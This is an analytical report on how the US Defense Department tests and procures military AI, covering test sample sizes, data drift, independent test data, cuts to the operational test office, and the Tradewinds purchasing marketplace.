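A conventional program follows rules people wrote. If a cockpit program warns the pilot when fuel drops below 500 pounds, a tester can read the rule and check what happens at 499 and 501. The truck finder in the toolkit example has no such rule. Its behavior comes from a huge set of numbers that a training program adjusted until its answers matched the labels on the training images. Nobody can read those numbers and predict what the tool will do with a new image.

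Testers therefore have to judge the tool from a sample of its answers, and they can draw conclusions only about conditions like those in the sample. A model that finds nearly every truck on a dry summer road may miss most of the trucks parked under trees. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, models often depend heavily on operating conditions in ways that are hard to predict.

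Those conditions also change after the tool reaches a unit. Winter comes, the Army fits a new camera, or the enemy starts covering its trucks with netting. Engineers call this data drift because the incoming data moves away from the training data. Drift can ruin a model even if nobody changes the software. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) includes declining performance over time among the concerns that set buying AI apart from buying other products.

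The usual remedy is to retrain the model on new images, but the new version may do better in snow and worse in the desert. Even two training runs on the same images can produce different models, because training involves chance. The manual tells testers to plan for this variation.

A single score can hide all of this. Suppose testers cut aerial photographs into 10,000 squares, 100 of which contain a truck. A useless model that never reports a truck labels 9,900 squares correctly, so its accuracy is 99 percent. A better model reports 120 trucks, and 80 of those reports are correct. Its accuracy is barely higher, at 99.4 percent, but its recall (the share of real trucks it finds) is 80 percent instead of zero. Its precision (the share of its reports that are correct) is 67 percent, so an analyst would find no truck in one of every three reports. Test plans under the manual must include all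 three measures, plus others that suit the mission.

### Fifty-nine trials without a failure

How much testing a system needs depends on how reliable it must be and how sure the buyer wants to be. Suppose a commander wants 95 percent confidence that the truck finder works at least 95 percent of the time. In each trial, an analyst uses the tool to search the images from one flight, and the trial succeeds if the analyst misses no convoy.

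If the true success rate were exactly 95 percent, the chance of two successes in a row would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, and the chance of *n* in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. The team wants that chance to fall below 5 percent, so that a tool of 95 percent reliability or worse would be unlikely to produce a perfect run. The chance is 5.1 percent after 58 flights and 4.9 percent after 59, so the team needs 59 flights without a failure.

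| Required success rate | Trials without a failure, for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 |
| 95 percent | 59 |
| 99 percent | 299 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 |

A team that wants to allow for one failure must plan 93 flights instead of 59. Even a tool that succeeds 99 percent of the time has only a 55 percent chance of completing 59 flights without a failure.

The calculation works only if the trials are independent and resemble the tool's real use. Fifty-nine flights over the same road on one sunny afternoon count as little more than one trial. If the commander wants the same assurance separately for summer, winter, night and heavy camouflage, the team needs 59 flights in each condition, or 236 in total.

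If the contractor retrains the model every month, the 59 flights in March measured only the March model's success rate. The June model's rate may be different, so testers can't assume the March result applies to it. Repeating the full test in all four conditions every month would take 2,832 flights a year, which no program could afford.

Testers can do part of this work without flying. Once a team has collected and labeled a library of images, it can automatically test each new version of the model on them and look for places where the answers got worse. If little has changed, the March flights are still a good reason to expect the June model to work, though they are no longer proof to the same standard. The team can then save its flights for conditions where the model's answers changed or a mistake could kill somebody. Shared test software is valuable because every program that retrains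 a model has to repeat the same checks.

### Who tests what

Several groups test a military AI system, and they answer to different people.

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Developer, inside or outside government | Trains the model and checks its performance during development |
| Developmental testers | Check the system against its specification; for some of the largest programs, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves their strategy |
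| Service operational test agencies | Test whether units can carry out realistic missions with the system |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Approves operational test plans for the programs on its oversight list, and reports to the defense secretary and Congress |
| The central AI office | Writes guidance on testing AI and works with the other offices on common tools |

DOT&E, like CDAO, can mean either the officer or the office. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included M16 rifles failing in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York antiaircraft gun doing badly in tests. It answers directly to the secretary so that a program manager with a deadline cannot overrule it.

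Under the manual, the CDAO issues guidance and best practices and helps the other offices with tools. It has less power over testing than the service test agencies, which plan and run the operational tests, or DOT&E, which must approve any departure from the manual for a system on its list.

### Test data that developers never see

The manual DOT&E issued in December 2024 requires programs to divide their data, because a model can do well on images it has already seen by memorizing them.

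| Data set | Purpose | Developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checks its learning and helps adjust its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measures the finished model's abilities and limits | Yes |
| Independent test | Measures performance in realistic operations | No |

The independent set cannot share any examples with the others. It has to include conditions that were not in the training data, and it can contain misleading or faulty inputs. Testers are also supposed to keep adding to it, which helps with retraining. If they used the same images for years, developers could tune the model to do well on those images without seeing them, by keeping the versions that scored well.

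For a purchased system, the division works only if the vendor cooperates. Testers who don't know which images trained the model can't be sure that their own images are new to it. The manual therefore makes program managers responsible for getting testers the training data and technical details, and test organizations are supposed to help write the contracts. GAO's April 2026 review found that DOD did not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, such as which testing terms had worked. A program manager writing a first AI contract may have to work out those terms alone. DOD agreed to change its policy.

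Operational testers must also study whether the people using a tool, such as analysts, can predict what it will do, notice when it behaves strangely, and react in time to prevent harm. Other tests cover attacks on the model, such as slipping bad examples into its training data or disguising a truck so that the model overlooks it.

Some of the most useful rules apply after a system is fielded. Each program needs a monitoring plan and a list of changes that would trigger new tests. Testers must help units detect drift and support ways to switch off a failing model or return to an earlier version. About six months after these rules took effect, three of the ten components in GAO's survey said they did not know whether anyone would monitor their system.

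As issued, the manual also left a large gap by excluding generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. DOT&E said it would add them when test procedures matured. That was reasonable in 2024, since testers had no settled way to score a chatbot's open-ended answers. But DOD later gave its whole workforce chatbots of the kind the manual excluded.

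### What the central office produced for testers

The JAIC started work on testing early. In April 2020 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's computing, asked companies for ideas on software that could assess machine learning for the JAIC, as Nelson reported in *DISA Issues AI Test Evaluation Tech Support RFI* (2020). The JAIC wanted the software to support its planned Joint Common Foundation, so it tied testing to a platform that DOD later abandoned. That year the center also ran a 10-week pilot with testers, product designers and buyers on how to apply the ethical principles.

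The JAIC had few finished combat systems to test. When GAO reported on AI for weapons in February 2022, most of the department's warfighting AI was still in development. The center's testing work therefore mainly prepared for later decisions.

Its successor wrote guidance on four kinds of testing, which CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes. For the truck finder, they would work like this:

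- In model testing, the team runs the model on images with known answers and records its mistakes.
- In systems integration testing, it connects the model to the aircraft's camera and the analysts' software, and checks that the whole arrangement works securely.
- In human systems integration testing, it finds out whether the tool helps analysts understand what they are seeing and decide what to do.
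- In operational testing, a unit uses the tool on a realistic mission against a realistic enemy.

Dividing the work this way helps a team find the cause of a failure. If the model does well on stored images but badly in flight, the camera connection may be compressing the pictures. If it does well in flight but analysts still miss trucks, the problem may be the display or the analysts' training.

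The CDAO's testing page also lists questions for organizations to ask themselves, including whether they have tools to monitor their AI continuously and clear signs for when to retire it. Like the toolkit, the questions don't require a component to stop if the answer is no.

The office's main test software is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). In November 2022 the CDAO asked companies for prototypes, as Bennet reported in *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation* (2022). The call focused on computer vision, software that classifies images or finds objects in them. According to Bennet, the call did not cover language processing, systems integration, evaluation of people working with machines, or performance monitoring, but the program hoped to address them.

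Starting with computer vision was a good choice because the military was already working with imagery, and image tasks have clear right and wrong answers that software can score. It also left some of the hardest problems for later, above all what happens once a model is in the field.

Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, a contractor's account, gives the best argument for the program. DOD's programs had been building their own test tools, with little assurance that the tools were mature or compatible across programs. A small Army team has no reason to spend a year building software that checks whether a model fails on blurred images when a central office can build it once for everyone.

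It is much harder to establish whether JATIC changed a decision. Kitware works on the program, so it has an interest in its success. In the conference presentation *Overview of the CDAO JATIC program*, Elliot and Mehmood promised lessons from the CDAO's experience of testing "critical AI systems", including how to measure drift and how to test AI connected to older equipment. That suggests the office did more than write software. But to tell whether testing had delayed, restricted or stopped a system, an outsider would need to know which system was tested, the result, and what its managers did next, and descriptions of the software don't include this.

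The systems that the central office presents as its successes, from the helicopter engine model and GAMECHANGER to GenAI.mil and the Swarm Forge drones, have no public test results. The public accuracy figures for Project Maven concern a system that began outside the central office. DOD may have good internal results for some of these tools, and some secrecy is justified because an enemy could exploit a targeting model's known weaknesses. That reason hardly applies to GAMECHANGER, a search engine for unclassified policy.

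Offices besides the CDAO also wrote guidance. The developmental test office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025, two months after DOT&E's manual. A companion guidebook on autonomous systems by the Department of Defense (2025) followed in September and lists the department's 2023 AI strategy among the policies testers should know.

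A program manager in late 2025 could therefore consult AI test guidance from three offices. Some of this division makes sense, since developmental and operational testers ask different questions. But the CDAO's guidance also covers operational testing, which is DOT&E's subject. The manual connects some of this work by referring testers to the CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit for details on the ethical principles. This gives the voluntary toolkit some weight in practice, because test plans must show how a system follows those principles.

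### The 2025 cuts to the independent testers

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganization of DOT&E. In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The order left DOT&E with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

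The official count of authorized civilian positions comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The totals below are the sums of GAO's rows.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
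| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other accounts give different staffing figures from before the cut. In a letter of August 12, 2026, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the two armed services committees cited GAO for a cut from 126 authorized civilians to 30. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people before the order, including 82 civilians. The count of 82 fits GAO's table if seven of the 89 posts were vacant. The 126 may date from an earlier authorization. By any of these counts, the office lost more than half its civilians in 2025. By January 2026 it had regained 15 of the 59 positions that GAO's table shows it lost.

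None of the rows in GAO's table is for AI. An AI tool on an aircraft would presumably go to the air warfare staff, who also have to judge engines, radars and missiles. DOT&E staff told GAO that the cuts had given them more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Someone who understands tanks can learn to check whether a model's test images overlap its training images, but could easily miss the problem with too many programs to watch.

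The staff also lost access to test data for about two months because the order stopped a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit research center that manages DOD's raw test data. They lost secure workspace too, which made classified programs harder to oversee. DOT&E staff told GAO that the loss of experts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented operational faults.

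The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office merged some entries and reviewed the rest against set criteria, so the drop was not simply a result of having fewer people. For example, it removed a chemical weapons detector because development had stabilized and no major upgrades remained. Even so, the four warfare areas had about six programs per position in January 2026, up from about four before the staff cuts.

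GAO also found that staff worried the services could use the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for building and fielding prototypes, to avoid some operational tests. The lawmakers' letter, citing GAO, says that in February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 middle tier efforts were on the list. The letter does not give a separate figure for AI programs, but a department trying to field AI quickly has a reason to use a fast route.

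GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, and programs do sometimes wait for reviews that add little. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E rated testing as adequate in 16 of 26 system evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, similar to the previous nine years. But that fiscal year ended four months after the order, so most of the tests had probably happened, or at least had approved plans, before the cuts. The fiscal 2026 figures will be a better guide to the cuts' effect on testing.

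The public may not get to see them. The lawmakers wrote that by July 31, 2026, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. The latest report, published in March, had included the oversight list as an appendix. DOT&E's official page, *T&E Oversight List* (2026), has a link dated July 2 that requires a DOD access card. A company or journalist can no longer check there whether independent testers are watching a particular AI program.

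Congress had already tried to protect the office in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The lawmakers said in August that the department was not meeting that requirement and asked for the analysis behind the cuts. GAO reported that DOT&E was still analyzing its workload in June 2026, a year after losing the staff.

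### What DOT&E's latest report says about AI

In its March 2026 report, DOT&E treats AI mainly as something the department is not yet equipped to test. It wrote that measuring the performance and risks of AI systems takes people skilled in software integration and data analysis, and that it would study where the test workforce lacked expertise after the recent reductions. It also asked for simulated test ranges for autonomous systems and more experts on AI in cyberattack and defense.

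DOT&E said it had completed a report, requested by the Senate Armed Services Committee, on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, promised to work with other offices to overhaul test policy and manuals. The overhaul would be an opportunity to cover generative AI. Quade also wanted to reduce or remove the barriers between contractor, developmental and operational testing.

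Combining the tests could suit AI well, because one large test at the end comes too late for a model that changes every month. According to the lawmakers' letter, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that DOD's policies for most weapons spending largely failed to bring testers in early. In August 2026 the lawmakers wrote that DOD had not yet acted on any of the report's 13 recommendations.

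But combined testing means DOT&E will rely more on data that contractors and program offices collected. Someone has to check that a contractor did not leave out flights that went badly, and DOT&E now has far fewer people to do it.

The report's general results support continued testing with real units. DOT&E could judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems in fiscal 2025 and found four fully effective. Immature software and poor design for human users were common problems. These were military systems of all kinds, so the figures are not a failure rate for AI. In ten of its 28 system evaluation reports, DOT&E had too little data from early fielding or early testing to judge at least one aspect of performance.

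In fiscal 2025, DOT&E also rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because the programs lacked the resources to check their simulations against reality. Those refusals are small, but they are clearer evidence of testers affecting a program than anything public about the central office's products.

### Did the central office's test staff grow?

The public evidence is indirect but points to a decline. A February 2025 organization chart put the CDAO's assurance work under the deputy for acquisition and assurance. DefenseScoop reported later that year that the acting deputy, Bonnie Evangelista, was among several senior officials who had left, and that the office had not publicly named a replacement. The Responsible AI Division, which also has testing and monitoring duties, was short-staffed as well.

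Budget papers for fiscal 2026 stated that the CDAO's chief technology officer "no longer exists or manages resources", according to DefenseScoop. That change is weaker evidence about testing, since the organization chart placed assurance elsewhere. None of these reports gives the number of testers, and the office may have replaced some of them with contractors or moved them to other teams during the reorganization. A headcount for each year since 2022 would show how the testing staff changed, and the department could publish one without revealing anything secret.

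### Testers inside the office that promotes AI

The main arguments for testing AI centrally are expertise and cost. Few people understand both machine learning and military testing, and the services compete with each other and with private companies to hire them. If each service builds its own tools, the smaller ones will probably go without. A common way to report results also helps everyone, because the Navy can't easily reuse an Army model if the two services measure errors differently.

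The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommended that the Air Force name one general or senior civilian as its champion for AI testing, with deep experience in both AI and testing and authority to make changes on behalf of the service's leaders. The committee also wanted the Air Force to settle how its test organizations and AI office would divide the work. These recommendations support concentrating strong expertise inside a service, close to the people who run its tests. A central Pentagon office could help such a champion without replacing one.

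The argument against is about incentives. The Super Intelligence Office is responsible for "putting SI tools in the hands of warfighters ..." according to the official announcement of its new name (reprinted in Soldier Systems Daily, 2026). The leaders of such an office look good when a tool arrives and bad when their own testers delay it. Even honest testers may start to accept borderline results if their boss has already announced the launch date. The 2025 chart put assurance and acquisition under the same deputy, so one person was responsible for both buying AI and finding fault with it.

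The August 2025 move added a similar conflict one level up, because the under secretary who now oversees the office also oversees the developmental testers, whose job includes giving independent analysis of test data to the officials who approve programs. An under secretary who wants to deliver AI quickly can pressure both. The move may also help, because one official can now make the AI office's software and the developmental testers' guidebooks work together.

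These arguments apply to different jobs. Deciding whether the truck finder is ready for a war requires independence, because it depends on judgment about which failures matter and how much evidence is enough. People without that independence can still build a tool that measures how well a model performs on blurred images, because other testers can inspect the code for errors and try it on models whose weaknesses they already know.

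The 2024 manual separates the two jobs fairly well. The central office supplies methods and tools, the service agencies keep the secret test data, and DOT&E monitors the most important programs from outside. This depends on DOT&E having enough staff to notice when a component skips a step, and the department cut that staff in 2025.

Independent testing is weakest for software that the central office runs itself, such as GenAI.mil. If the office's own staff test that software, they are judging work that their leaders' reputations depend on. The manual's rules for outside operational testing do not cover the generative AI in GenAI.mil. The department could ask one of the military services' test agencies to examine the chatbot with questions its developers had never seen, and publish the error rates for ordinary unclassified tasks.

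## Buying AI: special contract authority and the Tradewinds marketplace

DOD buys much of its AI from companies, so it settles many questions of testing and oversight when it signs a contract. Testers can examine a purchased model only as far as the seller allows, unless the contract gives them the right to do more. The central office worked mainly on signing contracts faster, first through its own contracting powers and later through an online marketplace called Tradewinds.

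### Why ordinary purchasing suits AI badly

Federal agencies usually buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a set of rules on matters such as competition and pricing. DOD designed its traditional acquisition process for hardware, and GAO describes it as typically linear and slow. An office writes its requirements, picks a contractor, waits for the product and then maintains it for years.

If the Army bought its truck finder this way, it might ask for a tool that finds 80 percent of the trucks in pictures from a particular camera. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that a contract under the regulation can take two years to award. By then the Army may have a new camera, and companies may sell much better models than the one it described.

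The contract also has to cover matters that a contract for real trucks could mostly ignore:

- Whether the vendor may use the Army's images to train products for other customers.
- Whether the Army can test each new version of the model, and refuse one that performs worse.
- How much the vendor must disclose about its training data.
- What the Army keeps if it changes suppliers. Four of 13 companies that GAO interviewed about their own AI purchases use "escrow clauses", which give them the source code if the vendor goes bankrupt.

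Each of these terms takes time to negotiate, and the buyer has to know enough to ask for it. A buyer in a hurry is likely to accept the vendor's standard license.

DOD already had faster ways to buy. In January 2020 it reorganized its purchasing into six pathways, and 21 programs were using the software pathway by July 2021. It can also sign other transaction agreements, which are mostly exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation. These agreements appeal to companies that don't normally sell to the military, partly because they leave more room to negotiate over intellectual property. GAO has warned that they could reduce accountability and transparency.

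### The JAIC's own contracting power

The JAIC began without the power to sign its own contracts and had to go through agencies such as the General Services Administration or the Defense Information Systems Agency. "We need our own acquisition authority," Jack Shanahan said in May 2020, according to C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon's artificial intelligence hub wants unilateral acquisition power* (2020). Shanahan, then a month from leaving as director, expected the existing arrangement to become too slow as the center spent more.

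A provision of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, reproduced in AGORA's *Acquisition authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, gave the center's director the contracting powers of an agency head, with conditions. DOD had to assign the center at least 10 full-time staff with relevant experience from its existing workforce. It also had to send Congress a plan before using the power.

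The director could commit up to $75 million to new contracts from each fiscal year's funds from 2021 to 2025, for a maximum of $375 million over five years. Inside Defense also reported the limit as annual. In fiscal 2021 it equaled 27 percent of the JAIC's budget, so the center would still have needed other agencies for its largest purchases.

There appears to be no public total for how much of this authority the JAIC and the CDAO used. GAO confirmed in 2023 that the CDAO had authority similar to the JAIC's, but did not report spending under it. Under the law as enacted, the power to sign new contracts ended on October 1, 2025.

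Congress had asked DOD to demonstrate, by March 15, 2022, a working capability bought under the new authority, and to explain how it had set the requirements, tested the product and handed it to its users. That account would be more useful than a spending total because it would cover most of what an evaluator needs to know about a purchase. DOD does not seem to have published one, and the deadline fell six weeks after the CDAO replaced the JAIC.

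### From pitch to contract

The JAIC called its new way of buying Tradewind, later Tradewinds, and DOD signed the first agreements under it in early 2021. The CDAO added the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace in November 2022. It is a catalog of short sales videos that any federal employee with a government email address can search. CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Announcement* (2025) sets out the rules, and a company with a truck finder to sell would go through them like this:

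1. The company records a video of no more than five minutes. It has to define the problem, explain how the product solves it, compare it with the alternatives and describe how the company charges. The video can't contain classified or proprietary information.
2. Staff check the format, normally within one business day. The most common reason for rejection is that the video is too long.
3. A panel of at least three people, one each from government, industry and academia, rates the video against a published rubric. A government official makes the final decision, normally within 30 days of the end of the month in which the company applied.
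4. If the official rates the product "awardable", it goes into the catalog. If not, the company gets the panel's comments and can try again.
5. An Army office that likes the video contacts the company, asks for a price and negotiates. The two sides can bargain over everything, including data rights, milestones and payment. The office then signs its own contract with its own money.

"Awardable" is a legal status meaning that the product has already been through a competition that satisfies federal law, so a buyer can negotiate with that one company without inviting others to bid. This lets the buyer skip the slowest part of an ordinary purchase. The same video can lead to contracts with several offices for research, a prototype or full production.

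A product can earn the label without anyone having tested it. Panelists judge whether it could meet some future need, not whether it meets a specific requirement. They do not score maturity, so a company at an early stage of development can earn the label, and they do not score whether the software already has security approval. The company also chooses what its video shows, so the truck finder's video might show only a sunny road with every truck neatly marked.

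Another risk is that panelists from industry will rate their competitors' products. The CDAO forbids them to rate anything in which they have a financial interest, requires ethics training and watches for inconsistent scores. It also argues that the risk is small because the videos contain nothing proprietary and a government official makes the final decision.

A buyer can still run any checks the panel did not. The Army, for example, could ask the company to run its model on images the company has never seen, and could write retesting into the contract. Each office decides whether to do so.

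### What the marketplace has bought

The CDAO's team published these figures itself. Those for fiscal 2024 come from Tradewinds' *Year in Review FY2024* (2024), and the rest come from the Tradewinds website. A dash means that neither source has a figure.

| Measure | Fiscal 2024 | 2025 | Total by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of awards | Over $200 million | $1.753 billion | $5.41 billion |
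| Number of awards | 32, by one account | 80 | – |
| Time to award | 51 days on average | 45 days (median) | – |
| Government organizations taking part | 32 | 113 | 196 |
| Submissions since launch | 967 | – | 4,509 |
| Rated awardable since launch | 395 | – | 1,559 |

The 2024 number of awards is doubtful. The foreword to the annual review gives 32 as the number of contracts Tradewinds had awarded, while a summary page gives 32 as the number of organizations making awards. Both could be true only if every organization signed exactly one contract.

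The 2025 awards averaged about $22 million each, up from roughly $6 million in fiscal 2024 if there were 32 contracts that year, so a few very large awards may account for much of the growth in value. About $3.5 billion of the total falls outside those two years, most of it presumably in 2026. The sums could also be contract ceilings, which DOD may never spend in full.

The Tradewinds marketplace takes digital and data products as well as AI. Its *Awarded Solutions*, a list of unclassified winners, includes a scanner for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals.

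The 2025 total was more than 23 times the annual limit Congress had set on the JAIC's own contracts. Tradewinds could grow this large because the components do the buying. The central office runs the competition, with help from an Army contracting office at Rock Island and an outside manager, the Applied Research Institute. This arrangement made the special contracting power less important than Shanahan had expected.

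The marketplace has also brought in new sellers. In fiscal 2024, 88 percent of awards went to "nontraditional" vendors. That category can include large commercial companies, since it covers firms that have not recently had a defense contract under the full federal cost accounting rules. For 2025, Tradewinds counted 221 new entrants to the department but made only 80 awards, so most of the entrants very likely did not win one.

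For many companies, an awardable rating has not yet led to a contract. The catalog held 395 products in September 2024, so the 80 awards made in 2025 could have gone to at most about a fifth of them. The rating takes little effort to get, though, and the CDAO warns companies that it does not guarantee a contract.

The number of purchases that led to lasting use is unknown. Tradewinds says its monthly figures highlight "engagement, awards, and adoption", but they cover organizations, dollars, submissions and awardable products, none of which measures adoption. The list of winners gives the vendor and the product but not the buyer, and it doesn't distinguish a contract for a six-month trial from one for a tool that a whole division relies on.

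The CDAO added a section to the marketplace for prototypes that a DOD office has already bought competitively and judged successful, so that another office can go straight to production. The number of prototypes that move into production this way would be the best public measure of transition if the CDAO reported it.

### The large contracts

Advana is the large central program with the fullest public record. Booz Allen's contract to expand it, which the CDAO inherited, was worth more per year than the JAIC's annual limit. The contract led to lasting use, since DOD still runs the platform's successor, but it also left the department dependent on one company, and the follow-on work went to a single contractor too. Private companies in GAO's 2023 review said they try to avoid similar dependence, for example by making sure that at least one other vendor could do the job.

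The CDAO also set up several standing agreements that any DOD office could order from, covering AI testing, data preparation and the hiring of AI experts through contractors. The central office settles the terms in advance, and each office then places its own orders. These agreements could do a lot to improve contracts, because one team of specialists can write a good testing clause that hundreds of buyers reuse. But an agreement delivers nothing until an office places an order, so its existence is weak evidence of better contracts.

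### Guidance that waited for the center

A marketplace helps people who already know what to ask for, but others need more help. GAO reported in June 2023 that DOD had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and that the Army, Navy and Air Force had none of their own.

The central office had contributed to the gap. The office of the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, which writes purchasing policy, had been working on AI guidance. An official there told GAO that the creation of the CDAO paused this work until the new office had a clear plan. At the time of the report, the CDAO had neither a concrete plan nor a timeline. The official may have wanted to blame another office for the delay, but this is still one of the clearest cases in which centralizing the work stopped something already under way.

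Meanwhile, several organizations wrote their own guides. The Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced a guidebook, and the Defense Innovation Unit wrote worksheets on the ethical principles. Tradewinds offered a project guide and a list of questions about intellectual property and data rights. GAO found good advice in several of these, but none of it was official policy. An Army official said that commands could buy AI as they saw fit. A Navy official called the CDAO helpful but said the Navy did not depend on it.

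To show what guidance could contain, GAO collected 31 factors that the 13 companies considered when buying AI, many of them about proof of performance. Two companies sometimes withheld their performance measures from vendors during early trials and had their own experts examine the results. DOD's 2024 test manual later set a similar requirement for independent test data.

GAO made four recommendations, and DOD agreed to all of them. In August 2026 GAO still listed all four as open.

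| Who should write guidance | Status | Latest published update |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO, for the whole department | Open, partially addressed | Drafting a decision aid in May 2025 |
| Army | Open | No new timeline by March 2025 |
| Navy | Open | Waiting for DOD in February 2025, while some commands drafted their own policy |
| Air Force | Open | Expected to finish by January 2026 |

GAO designed its recommendations so that the services would write their guidance after DOD issued the department-wide version. This would keep the four documents consistent, but a delay in the first could hold up the other three. The Navy said it would update its guidance within 90 days of the CDAO's AI strategy. DOD had already issued one strategy in November 2023 and issued another in January 2026. If the Navy meant the second, its 90 days ran out in April 2026. GAO's published notes on the services are more than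 a year old, so the services may have made progress since then.

### Thirteen purchases at four agencies

GAO's April 2026 review moved from policy to actual purchases. Its auditors studied 13 AI acquisitions at DOD, the Department of Homeland Security, the General Services Administration and VA, and analyzed 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the 13 were military:

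- NIPRGPT, the Air Force's experimental chatbot, which the service supported through an agreement with the Wright Brothers Institute.
- Cyclops, Army software that helps the planned XM-30 combat vehicle find targets.
- Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to provide AI infrastructure and testing services.
- Maven, at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which finds possible targets in imagery for people to assess.

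None of the four is a CDAO purchase, so the review cannot show whether the central office buys better or worse than the components. It does show difficulties that any buyer faces, since officials at all the agencies and at the Department of Commerce described the same six kinds.

| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Too few technical experts | VA staff struggled to set criteria for choosing among vendors |
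| Rights to data and intellectual property | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a model's damage assessments with its partners |
| Slow purchasing | FEMA could not meet its deadlines by awarding a new contract |
| Unclear requirements and contract terms | VA's standard security language was out of date |
| Testing before and after purchase | Officials at the government's standards institute said that no universal AI tests existed |
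| Prices and overall cost | Linchpin staff said buyers counted the cost of training a model but forgot the computing needed to run it |

One vendor's proposal for the XM-30 would have charged about $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI licenses, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army turned it down and is looking for a cheaper licensing model. A buyer who looked only at the first few test vehicles might have accepted, since licenses for ten of them would have cost $3 million a year.

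DOD funded Maven early on without well-defined requirements, to get the technology as quickly as possible. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliveries because the contracts did not define the vendors' obligations clearly enough. The program has since added performance measures before awarding follow-on work, and it held a two-day meeting of lawyers, buyers and program staff on data rights. It also gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to bigger ones.

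The people running the truck finder could use all of these lessons, but DOD's policies did not require anyone to write them down. The other three agencies had no such requirement either. VA retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 without documenting why it had fallen short, although it was buying other tools for the same purpose. Officials at all four agencies said they had to figure out how to buy AI on their own.

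CDAO officials told GAO in 2023 that they planned to publish lessons learned through Tradewinds. In 2026, GAO found no systematic collection of such lessons anywhere in the department, and it directed its recommendation to the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment rather than the CDAO. DOD agreed with the recommendation, but GAO still listed it as open in July 2026.

### An evaluation without the purchasing

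An independent review of the CDAO's own buying would fill the gap that GAO left. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon IG office shares new details about its unfolding evaluation* reported that the DoD Inspector General's 2024 evaluation was meant to include one, but the evaluators later narrowed it to strategy and policy. The cover memo of the November 2024 report still has "Acquisition Process" in its subject line, while the title in the Inspector General's press release has "Services and Governance".

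No one appears to have evaluated the purchasing since. The Inspector General's later audit of the CDAO covered Advana's connections to other systems, not how the office chose or managed its contractors. The marketplace grew from about $200 million in awards to more than $5 billion in the two years after September 2024, and the only public account of it in that time has been the office's own.

### Faster contracts, unproven terms

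There is fairly good evidence that Tradewinds made buying faster. Its median of 45 days is far below the two years that VA leaders described, and almost 200 government organizations have joined the voluntary marketplace. The comparison slightly overstates the gain, because the 45 days probably leave out the one to two months that a company waits for the panel's rating, and VA's figure is an upper limit from a different agency. A fairer test would compare marketplace purchases with similar DOD purchases made the ordinary way. Even so, an office that finds the product it needs in the catalog almost certainly signs a contract sooner than it would by starting from scratch.

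It is much harder to say whether the terms improved. Tradewinds lets buyers negotiate everything and gives them a list of questions to ask about data rights, which is more help than most offices had before. But freedom to negotiate mainly benefits the side with better lawyers and engineers, and GAO found that agencies did not have enough technical experts. The vendor also knows that the buyer can sign without a new competition. Vendors of awardable products compete on price only if the buyer contacts more than one of them.

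To save time, FEMA staff ordered a planning tool under an existing contract, whose terms kept them from requiring the vendor to test the tool after the award. A marketplace purchase can avoid this problem because each buyer writes a new agreement. But a buyer who signs in 45 days still has to remember to ask for testing, and the department-wide guidance that might include a reminder is unfinished.

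In GAO's review, the military examples of better contract terms came from program teams. The Army itself rejected the XM-30 price, and Maven's staff learned from their own weak contracts. Any evidence that the central office improved terms should be in the contracts that components signed through Tradewinds, which are not public.

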